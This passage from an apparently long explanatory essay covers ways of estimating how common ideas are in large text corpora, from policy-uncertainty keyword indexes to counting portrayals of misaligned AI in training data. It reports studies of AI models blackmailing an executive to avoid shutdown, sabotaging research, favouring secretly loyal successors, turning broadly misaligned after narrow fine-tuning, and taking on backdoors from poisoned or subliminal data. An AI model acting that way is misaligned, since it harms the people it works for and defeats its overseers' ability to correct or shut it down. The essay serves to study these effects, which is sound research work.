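The main result is that the share of reports mentioning a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, about fifteenfold. Over those years "AI" became a fashionable label, and companies may have started to use it for systems they had previously called something else. If the filter's recall had risen from 50% to 95% as a result, the true increase would be a little under eightfold. That would still be a large increase, so companies probably do write far more about AI risk than they did in 2020, but the factor of fifteen is less certain. The labeled passages can't show whether recall changed over the period, because they come from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024.

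Reading a random sample of the rejected passages would give an estimate of how many relevant ones the filter misses. Since almost all of the rejected passages would be irrelevant, the sample would have to be large, and the filter was meant to avoid that much reading.

### Sampling without keywords

Another approach is to judge every document in a random sample of the corpus. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) did this with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken about once a month. The researchers drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They then ran every page through a program that detects AI-written text.

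About one in ten of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. With 10,000 pages, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, however large the web is. Pages were selected without using a word list, so those with unexpected wording were as likely to be included as any others. The sample represents only the pages Common Crawl collects, which exclude most pages behind paywalls or logins.

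The detector misclassifies some pages, but Pew Research Center could estimate its false-positive rate from snapshots taken before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which should contain very little AI-written text. The detector flagged about 1% of those pages. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected share for July 2026 is 9.1% if the detector finds all AI-written pages and 11.4% if it finds 80% of them. This check is rarely available for ideas, because few ideas have a date before which nobody could have expressed them.

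Random sampling works well for common content. If an idea appears in 0.1% of pages, a random sample of 490,000 pages should contain about 490 examples, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 9% if the labels are right. If the idea appears in one page in a million, the same sample would contain 0.49 examples on average, with a 61% chance of containing none. Yet a corpus of 6 billion documents would contain about 6,000 examples. To estimate that frequency to within 10%, someone would have to judge almost 400 million random pages.

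### Combining human labels with cheap ones

Human readers can label a few thousand documents, while a keyword search can label billions. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses both. It needs a random sample that people have labeled and cheap labels for both the sample and the whole corpus:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (cheap rate in corpus − cheap rate in sample)

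The last part corrects for luck in drawing the sample. Suppose people read 1,000 random papers from the collection that Bianchini and colleagues studied and find that 13.0% involve AI. The keywords flag 10.5% of the same papers but only 9.0% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contains too many AI papers. λ sets how strongly to adjust for this, and the method uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For these keywords, that value is about 0.75, which gives 13.0 + 0.75 × (9.0 − 10.5) = 11.9%.

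The human labels determine the level of this estimate, so poor keywords do not bias it much. They don't improve it either, and λ moves toward zero. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable in cases where the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates failed. Fiedler still advises treating all estimates with more caution when the automated labels are poor, rather than just switching methods.

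How much the search labels help depends on how strongly they correlate with the human ones. For the AI papers, they would make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,800. For the idea with a prevalence of 0.1% and the same error rates, 1,000 human labels would be worth only about 1,020, because nearly all matches are false. The search labels therefore help least with rare ideas, where random sampling most needs supplementing. For these ideas, researchers usually do better to sample matched and unmatched documents separately and accept a wide range for what the search missed.

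### The economic policy uncertainty index

Economists have produced what is probably the most successful measure of an idea by keywords. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, wanted to track how much uncertainty there is about economic policy and its effects. They count articles in ten American newspapers that contain at least one term from each of three groups:

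| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Economy | economic, economy |
| Uncertainty | uncertain, uncertainty |
| Policy | Congress, deficit, Federal Reserve, legislation, regulation, White House |

"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" divides each newspaper's monthly count of matching articles by the number of articles the newspaper published that month. It then puts these rates on a common scale, averages them across newspapers, and sets the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100. The resulting index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the Gulf Wars and the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. Commercial data providers distribute it to banks, hedge funds and companies.

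The index avoids some of the problems with frequency estimates because it isn't presented as a prevalence. If the recall r and the false-positive rate f stay constant, the flagged rate q = f + (r − f)p is a linear function of the prevalence p, so the two rise and fall together. Their correlation could then be perfect even if the query misses most of the relevant articles.

Baker and colleagues tested their keywords with unusual care. Teams of students spent 18 months reading and labeling 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012, using a 65-page manual. The researchers tried about 32,000 combinations of policy terms and kept the one with the lowest sum of false-positive and false-negative rates. An index built from the students' labels correlated with the keyword index at 0.86 by quarter and 0.93 by year. The difference between the two indexes was almost unrelated to economic growth, so errors in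 the keywords are unlikely to create a false link between policy uncertainty and recessions. Versions of the index built from right-leaning and left-leaning newspapers correlated at 0.92.

However, the students in the audit read only articles that already contained the economy and uncertainty terms, about 0.5% of all articles. This filter was sensible for choosing policy terms, because nearly all other articles would have been useless for that purpose. But it means the audit cannot show how many articles express uncertainty in other words. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also raises the correlations, because both indexes include the share of articles that pass it.

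Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the partial US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, of which fewer than 2% contained their keywords for uncertainty. They concluded that political turmoil need not raise policy uncertainty. They may be right, but the search would have given the same result if journalists had expressed uncertainty in other words, for example by writing that nobody knew when the offices would reopen.

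*Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection with examples such as an article that says it "remains unclear" whether the government will introduce hiring incentives. The paper also questions the human labels. Only 16% of the articles had more than one reader, and agreement on these was moderate (alpha = 0.60). When ten new annotators read 37 of them, they matched the original labels 70% of the time where the first readers had all agreed and 50% of the time where they had not. Some articles therefore seem to be ambiguous.

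On audited articles from 2007 to 2012, the keywords had a precision of 61% and a recall of 69%. A simple classifier trained on the audit did slightly better, with 69% precision and 72% recall. But when Keith and colleagues applied both to 20 years of the *New York Times*, the resulting indexes correlated at only 0.38, which they consider a concern for the validity of the keyword index.

The concern applies at least as much to the classifier. It put the prevalence at around 20% or 40% of all articles, depending on how its results were added up. Both figures are hard to believe for a newspaper that also covers sport, crime and the theater. The classifier was trained only on the audited articles, 42% of which were positive and all of which contained the filter's terms. The low correlation shows that the choice of method matters, but not which index is better.

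Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, challenged the keywords more strongly by training language models on the audit labels. The best model had a recall of 82%, compared with 45% for the keywords. Some of the models were not trained on articles from 2006 to 2012. For those years, their monthly indexes correlated with the human labels at 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.24 for the keyword index. Chance affects all these numbers because only about ten articles per month were audited, but the models and the keywords were tested on the same articles.

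Hartley's 45% is for articles going back to 1900, while Keith and colleagues' 69% is for recent ones. The gap suggests that the keywords miss more in older articles, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same terms. Baker and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and added "tariff", "war" and several business terms for their historical index.

Badly scanned newspapers cause a far larger loss. Hartley applied the keywords and a language model to about 360 million American newspaper articles from 1800 to 1964, whose digital text is full of misread letters. The keywords matched 0.003% of the articles, and the model flagged between 1% and 3%. Many of the articles flagged only by the model are probably false positives, since the audit has no labels from before 1900 and none for articles without the filter's terms. But 0.5% of modern articles pass just two of the three word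 groups, and the keyword rate in the old newspapers is so far below this that comparing the two archives would be meaningless.

Better labels also changed an economic finding. In data from 1900 to 1950, stock returns tended to be lower in months when the published keyword index rose. This relationship disappeared with the language model's index, but returned when Hartley counted only articles with a negative tone, at least with the model's less strict settings. The keywords had apparently matched alarmed coverage more often, while the model also included calm reports about undecided policies. Both kinds of article count as policy uncertainty under the audit's manual, but investors seem to have reacted mainly to the alarming kind. The keyword index may therefore predict returns better because it measures something narrower than policy uncertainty.

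## Counting depictions of AI in training data

The economists who built the policy uncertainty index checked their keywords against thousands of labeled articles. Nobody seems to have done a comparable check for portrayals of AI in language models' training data, although many people want to know how common sinister portrayals are.

Interest in counting depictions of AI comes from a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out in 2025. A model is misaligned if its behavior conflicts with what its developers intend, for example if it deceives them. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text about all kinds of characters, including AIs. Developers then teach it to act as an AI assistant, in what is called post-training. If most of the AIs in its pretraining text lie to people and resist shutdown, the model may learn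 to predict such behavior from any AI, including itself. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Turner calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real.

Public claims about how much text depicts AI are vague. Transformer puts the number of stories, papers and discussions about rogue AI on the internet at "thousands, likely millions". Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, writes that models have learned from thousands of stories, novels and film scripts about AI, most of them negative. Neither article gives a source for its number, and a range from thousands to millions is too wide to be of much use. In a corpus the size of RedPajama, 5,000 stories would be about one document in 186,000, and a million would be about one in 930.

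*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) claims that analyses of open models reveal a "massive preponderance" of fiction in their training data, and cites Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA. But in the data mixture described in Meta's paper, books of all kinds make up 4.5% and general web pages 82%. Some of those web pages contain fiction, but the paper does not measure how many.

Lexical search can reliably count fixed phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in the Dolma corpus, and occurs thousands of times per billion in two collections of post-training data. Search works here because chatbots repeat the phrase word for word, but stories have no set wording for how an AI behaves, so their depictions can't be counted the same way.

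### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, connected some of Claude's worst test results to expectations the model had learned in pretraining. In the best-known test, Claude reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut Claude down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

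Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations for the misaligned behavior: post-training accidentally rewarded it, or it came from the pretrained model and post-training did too little to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second is "largely responsible". When it ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off. If post-training had been rewarding misalignment, it should have risen.

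In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character, leaving the model to fall back on more general expectations about AIs under other names.

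Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories reduced misalignment in the tests, even though they were not about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

These are measurements, but the link to science fiction is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues present it as one, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories. They did not count the science fiction in Claude's training data or train a version of Claude without it. Good stories could improve a model by giving it an example to follow, even if bad ones had never harmed it.

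The expectations could also have come from news reports, research on AI safety or stories about people. In 2023, researchers estimated which training passages had most influenced a model's answer that it would rather not be shut down. The top passage featured HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next was about a man dying of thirst who comes face to face with a snake, so even an accurate count of AI stories would leave it out.

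Some news coverage expressed less uncertainty than Anthropic had. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the "original source" of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) omitted that this was a belief. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected one of its own articles, which had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

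### A filter with 685 terms

A more direct test is to train one model with text about AI and another without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with a blocklist that removes every document containing certain terms or pairs of terms. They wrote the list by hand and sorted it into nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | needs a partner |
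| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | only with an entity |
| Existential risk | 33 | existential risk, extinction | only with an entity |
| Science-fiction AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | instant |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | instant |
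| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | instant |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | instant |

The filter removes any document that contains one of the 221 instant terms. It also removes any document that contains both one of the 128 entities and one of the 336 terms from the four categories listed below the entities, which gives 43,008 possible pairs. The two terms can be anywhere in the document, and the filter ignores capitalization.

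The pairs let the filter catch stories about robots that have no famous name. "The robot kills its inventor" contains such a pair, but so does a page that mentions a robot vacuuming the floor in one paragraph and a frost that kills tomatoes in another. "Goals" is presumably on the list because writers on AI risk discuss what goals an AI might have, but a report on a robot football tournament would also contain the word. Some instant terms are ambiguous too. "LLM" can also mean a law degree, a transformer can be a piece of electrical equipment, and Miri is a city in Malaysia.

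### Why 9.30% is not the prevalence of misalignment stories

The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but that figure is not the share that depicts AI turning on people. Tice and colleagues wanted the filter to remove discussion of AI in general, so an introduction to neural networks is a correct match for their purpose and a false positive for anyone counting misalignment stories. Technical terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers" dominate the 20 keywords that triggered the filter most often.

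Those 20 keywords also include the pairs "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk", which Tice and colleagues describe as related to AI safety. "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but in medicine it usually means a heart attack, and medical texts often discuss the risk of one. Texts about insurance often mention both agents and risk. Unless the filter excludes these meanings, many of its matches probably have nothing to do with AI.

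Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they chose recall over precision. They also limited flagging to less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% flagged rate partly reflects how much text they were willing to lose. With a limit of 5%, they would have needed a narrower list, and the flagged rate would have fallen without any change in the corpus.

It is also unclear whether 9.30% is a share of tokens or of documents. The paper calls it a share of the "data", and reports that 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens remained, which is exactly what removing 9.30% of the tokens would leave. If it is a share of tokens, the share of documents is probably lower, because long documents are more likely to contain a listed term.

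A flagged document can be harmless. One is a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, where a board advising the US Department of Defense collected opinions on the ethical use of AI. It mentions a 200-pound robot that finds land mines for the army and a suggestion that AI could help reduce civilian casualties. No machine in the printed excerpt deceives or attacks anyone.

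A second example is from a podcast transcript. Most of the printed passage advertises a free course on networking, and the attached training question is about the course's name. The guest then says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other human-like species of equal intelligence. Tice and colleagues describe this as a reference to conflict between humans and AIs. The passage doesn't mention AI, though the guest may have been leading up to it. In a separate analysis, the language model GPT-5.1 apparently also marked these documents for removal, so they may be closer to the target than a typical match.

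Tice and colleagues report no precision for the blocklist. If one in ten flagged documents were about misaligned AI, these documents would make up roughly 0.9% of the corpus, and if one in a hundred were, roughly 0.09%. Any stories the filter missed would add to these estimates.

### A test that the list was built to pass

To check for misses, Tice and colleagues labeled 529 documents, some about AI and some not. They classed a document as relevant if it discussed AI misalignment or showed intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people, and 230 met this definition. They designed the list to catch all 230 while staying under the 10% limit.

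Perfect recall on these documents would be weak evidence of high recall in the corpus, because the researchers used them to develop the list. If the list missed a relevant document, they could add a term from it and try again. A fair test needs relevant documents that the researchers did not use to develop the list.

New documents from the same sources would not be enough either. Most of the 529 documents were web pages that contained science-fiction terms, or articles from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and from a collection of AI safety literature. The web pages got into the set because they contained the kind of words the filter looks for, and people who write about AI safety use the field's vocabulary.

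The story about Marta and the ship's voice is very unlikely to have entered such a set, because it contains no science-fiction term and is not an article about AI safety. The same is true of the golem tale, which can be told without words for machines. Even if the web contained a million stories like these, the labeled set could have looked the same, and the list could still have caught all 230 relevant documents. To find out how many such stories the list missed, someone would have to sample the documents that the filter kept.

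Tice and colleagues write that the filter captures most references to AI and nearly all negative portrayals of it. The claim about references is plausible because people who write about AI usually name it, but the claim about negative portrayals goes beyond the paper's evidence, especially for fiction.

### Training models on different stories

Tice and colleagues trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The first learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage called midtraining, from 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. The second learned from a filtered version of the same data, in which randomly repeated documents from the remaining text replaced what was removed. The other two learned from the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by language models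 in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations choosing a misaligned action in one model's set and an aligned action in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model what it would do in 4,174 situations, giving it two actions to choose from each time. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook questions, to test whether the effects would carry over to them.

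The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt said that it was an AI assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
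| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced them far more. Much of both effects remained after the models went through identical post-training. When the prompt also called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had been trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the one trained with the added documents about well-behaved AIs.

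The good examples may have had their effect partly because they resemble the test. Each article question had about 2,800 matching documents in which an AI made the right choice. The textbook questions only partly address this worry, because the same model wrote them and they cover many of the same risks.

Every question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, and any habit of choosing by position pulls a score toward 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest such habit, but this could explain the whole gap between 31% and 45% only if the model answered about three-quarters of the questions by position alone, and Tice and colleagues describe the bias as small. They also trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance.

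After post-training, the model trained with added stories of misaligned AIs behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior might make it easier for post-training to suppress. When they added such documents only during midtraining, using about a tenth as many tokens, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action on 47% of article questions, compared with 27% when the documents were spread over all of training. If this holds up, even a perfect count of the depictions of misaligned AIs in a corpus would poorly predict how a model trained on it behaves.

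Other researchers have since tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that adding documents relevant to alignment late in pretraining could steer a model's motivation in simple cases. It concludes that public evidence is not yet enough to say that the method can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

### Objections to removing text about AI

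In online discussions of the experiment, several people doubted that developers should filter out text about AI at all. One objection is that a model needs such text to learn which actions people consider wrong for an AI. If flawed training rewards cheating on tasks, a model trained on text about this problem may recognize it, while a model without that text may draw worse conclusions about what kind of AI it is. The filtered model would also be less useful for research on AI risk or for advising governments about it.

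Another critic worried that a model that had never read about AI villains might go wrong in a narrower way that nobody detects. Current models that learn one bad habit sometimes start to act like cartoon villains in unrelated conversations, which is alarming but serves as an easily noticed warning sign.

Tice and colleagues consider their blocklist likely unsuitable for production, and their results give developers little reason to use it. When they filtered the text in addition to adding good examples, misaligned choices after post-training fell only from 12% to 11%. A developer who adds good examples may therefore not need to find or count the bad ones.

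A more basic objection is that a capable AI would resist shutdown even if its training data included no stories about AI doing so, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The experiment can't rule this out for more capable systems. It shows that text about AI can affect how small models answer questions, but misalignment could also have other causes.

### How a crude filter can support an experiment

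Tice and colleagues defend the blocklist as a way to find out whether text about AI affects a model's behavior. To do that, they needed to remove most of the text and could accept losing some harmless pages with it. The loss did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its average score on seven standard tests after post-training was 0.48 with filtering and 0.49 without.

This reasoning holds even though nobody knows the filter's precision or its recall. Here are two imaginary corpora that would both produce the observed flagged rate:

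| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about misaligned AI | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of these that the filter catches | 90% | 60% |
| Flagged documents about misaligned AI | 0.45% | 3% |
| Other flagged documents | 8.85% | 6.3% |
| Flagged rate | 9.30% | 9.30% |
| Documents about misaligned AI that remain | 0.05% | 2% |

Depictions of misaligned AI are ten times as common in corpus B, but the flagged rate does not show this. In both cases, the filtered model is still trained on far fewer of these documents than the unfiltered one. If the two models then behave differently by more than chance would explain, something in the removed text caused the difference. Stories that the filter misses make the two models' training data more alike, so they would normally make the effect look too small rather than create one.

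The filter's poor precision makes it unclear which of the removed texts account for the fall from 45% to 31%. The filter removed stories about murderous computers, but also machine-learning tutorials, news about AI companies and perhaps many texts about cardiology. Isolating the effect of the stories would require removing only them and comparing the result with that of removing an equal amount of neutral text about AI.

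The filter's recall would matter much more if the experiment had found no effect. One reply to the objection about shutdown was that filtering could test it, because a model that seeks power without having read about power-seeking AIs cannot be imitating them. That argument works only if the filter has removed nearly all such portrayals, including those that contain no word from the list. If Tice and colleagues had found misaligned choices at 45% both with and without filtering, they could not have told whether the portrayals had no influence or the filter had missed enough of them to preserve their effect.

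## Whether the contents that shape a model's values can be inventoried

The blocklist experiment could work without a count, because it only had to remove most of the text about AI. An inventory is more ambitious. It would list the contents of a corpus that affect how a model behaves, such as the norms that authors accept and the characters they portray, and give the frequency of each. A sceptic can argue that nobody could produce one, because it has four requirements:

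1. a list of categories, fixed before the count begins
2. a test for each category that people or programs can apply consistently
3. a way to apply the tests to billions of documents
4. a reason to think that these categories are the ones that affect the model

If any of the first three fails, the count is impossible or unreliable. If the fourth fails, the count may be accurate but is of little use for understanding the model.

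### What counts as one persona

According to a common view, a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people whose writing it reads, and post-training then forms an assistant from a mixture of these personas. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the meaning of "persona" usually "stays vague", and define it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona if their values stay the same.

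This definition helps explain why a model would learn personas, since knowing who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, but it is much harder to use for counting them. Many web pages don't identify their authors, so a researcher can't tell which documents come from the same speaker, and can't learn from a single page what persists across several. If the researcher grouped similar documents instead, the number of personas would depend on how similar two speakers must be to count as one, so two cautious doctors could be counted as either one persona or two.

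Fictional characters are easier to tell apart because most have names. *OSPD* (2026), a project to train chatbots that stay in character, started with 17,966 characters from 771 books. It dropped 2,814 because their profiles had too little information and 3,247 because they had fewer than five conversations, and a further filter left 8,932. The number of characters counted in the same books can therefore double or halve depending on how much evidence is required for each. Where the notes on a character had no labels, GPT-5.1 sorted them into identity, personality, knowledge, style and history, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of 500 notes. But sorting facts about a known character is easier than deciding whether a text contains a persona at all.

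### Whether a list of norms can be closed

A single norm is easier to define than a persona, but a list of norms has no obvious end. *NormGenesis* (2025), which generates dialogues about social norms, uses 12 categories with ten norms each for English, Korean and Chinese, or 360 in total. The equal numbers come from the project's design and don't show how many norms of apology, for example, each language has.

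*Reading the Room* (2026) gives a reason a longer list would still be incomplete. Many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary, but communities enforce them consistently. To test whether language models can learn such norms from a community's reactions, the researchers put together 48 that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as a rule that posts must have more than 400 words. Any online forum can invent similar rules. A list written before reading the corpus would miss most of these rules, and a list written afterwards would not cover the next corpus.

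Broad categories avoid this problem. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few pairs, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) uses six of these pairs to label passages that link a moral value to a demand. However, it found candidate passages with a dictionary of words that suggest morality, so it can't show how often people moralize without those words.

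Researchers also use more than one such list. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brings together 16 labeled datasets that follow four frameworks of morals and values. A story about a woman who quits her job to find a cure for her father might count as care in one framework and as loyalty or achievement in another.

One way to avoid a fixed list of categories is to describe documents first and group the descriptions later. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attach short descriptions of topic, domain, action and people to pretraining documents so that a model's writing stays varied. A passage from an old novel, for instance, gets the topic "family relationships". Descriptions like these could reveal unexpected categories, but someone would still have to decide which ones belong together before counting them.

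### Surveys of values and political views

Despite these difficulties, researchers have surveyed some values in training data with reasonable agreement. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined three datasets for training assistants. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled four pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets.

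| | Obi and colleagues | Ceron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labeled by a program | about 410,000 | about 1.4 million |
| Categories | seven human values | left, right or neutral, then stance on eight policy issues |
| Agreement between people | alpha 0.85 on 200 texts | average kappa 0.65 on 200 texts |
| Check of the program | 84% of 500 labels correct | macro-F1 of 0.73 for leaning on news articles, 0.81 for stance |

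Obi and colleagues built their list of values from articles in nine journals, most of them in philosophy, and five annotators labeled 6,501 texts to train the classifier. In these texts, information seeking was the most common value (37%), followed by wisdom and knowledge (31%). Justice and rights came last, at 3.1%. The classifier's 84% accuracy is enough to show which values dominate, but not to measure the rare ones. If a fifth of its errors were texts wrongly labeled as justice and rights, they would add 3.2 percentage points to that value's share, roughly doubling it.

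For one dataset, Obi and colleagues combined the answers people preferred with those they rejected. Training pushes a model toward the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so a value that is common in both may have little effect. A label that shows only the presence of a value also omits the text's stance toward it. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) criticizes an earlier study of online discussions for this omission and adds a second model to detect whether a text supports the value.

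Ceron and colleagues used a program to label documents by political leaning. In their sample of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the OLMo 3 models, it labeled 3.8% of documents left-leaning and 2.2% right-leaning. Left-leaning documents were more common in all six datasets. That pattern may well be correct, but the percentages are less certain, because the program gave 14% of neutral articles a political label in the test on news. The error rate for ordinary web pages is presumably lower, but even a 2% rate would account for about a third of the documents labeled political in Dolma 3.

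The stances in a dataset also resembled those of the model trained on it, with an average correlation of 0.88 across the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show causation. The correlation also can't show which corpus a model learned its views from, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96. A model's views would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well.

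The third requirement, scale, is mainly a matter of cost. Minder and colleagues ran a safety classifier on about 500 million documents and found that harmful ones made up 5.5% of the tokens. Researchers can therefore label every document in a large corpus for a simple category. They can label random samples for harder categories, though the limits discussed earlier apply to rare content.

### Insecure code and malicious advice

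The most surprising evidence counts against the fourth requirement. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein note that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected to show the effect, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

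When the flawed code was requested for a security course, most of this misalignment disappeared. An inventory with the category "insecure code" would not distinguish the two datasets. The people compiling it could add a category for the code's purpose, but they would first have to realize that the purpose mattered.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which a reader would notice less easily, led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

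Wang and colleagues then looked for features (patterns in a model's internal activity) that became stronger after such training. The most influential one corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. The relevant content of the car advice therefore seems to have been the kind of character who would give it, which a topic label would not record.

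Whether training has this effect depends on the model and the conditions:

- Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of two runs. Three more showed it in one.
- In five of the seven runs on open models that showed it, stopping the training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the data taught.
- Wang and colleagues found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. They also found that 200 harmless examples could suppress misalignment from insecure code.
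- Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared insecure code with the same code framed as educational in a model with 14 billion parameters. Misaligned answers were no rarer with the educational framing (4.5% to 8.0%) than without it (1.8% to 5.2%).

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. The effects may still follow a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model shows a trained persona within the field of its training data roughly predicts how often it shows the persona elsewhere. The relationship was similar across model families. But a developer has to train a model and measure its behavior to make this prediction, and can't make it by reading the data alone.

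### Harmless facts that add up

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reports an even harder case for an inventory. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and fitted many other people, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century.

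*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adapts the biographical design to test whether facts in a prompt can have a similar effect. It describes each of 44 historical and fictional figures with 16 questions and answers about topics such as birthplace, hobbies and diet. The facts identify the person only in combination, so a classifier that judges each fact separately would have nothing to flag.

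*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a method for building many datasets that have such unexpected effects on a model's behavior. The researchers developed the datasets on a small model, then used them to train five others with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The intended effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. Auditors also tried to identify the side effects in a multiple-choice test. The most surprising effects were less general. When no auditor chose correctly, 53% of the datasets still worked on all five models, compared with 84% when several did.

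The effect of a document can also depend on which others accompany it. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input switches on. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on their own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model apparently learned from the clean examples that the bad behavior belonged only with the trigger. Nobody could predict that adding harmless text would strengthen a harmful effect by giving each document a fixed score and adding up the scores.

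### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases above, a careful reader might still guess the effect from the whole dataset, but even that seems impossible with subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who discovered it, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any outputs that referred to owls and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

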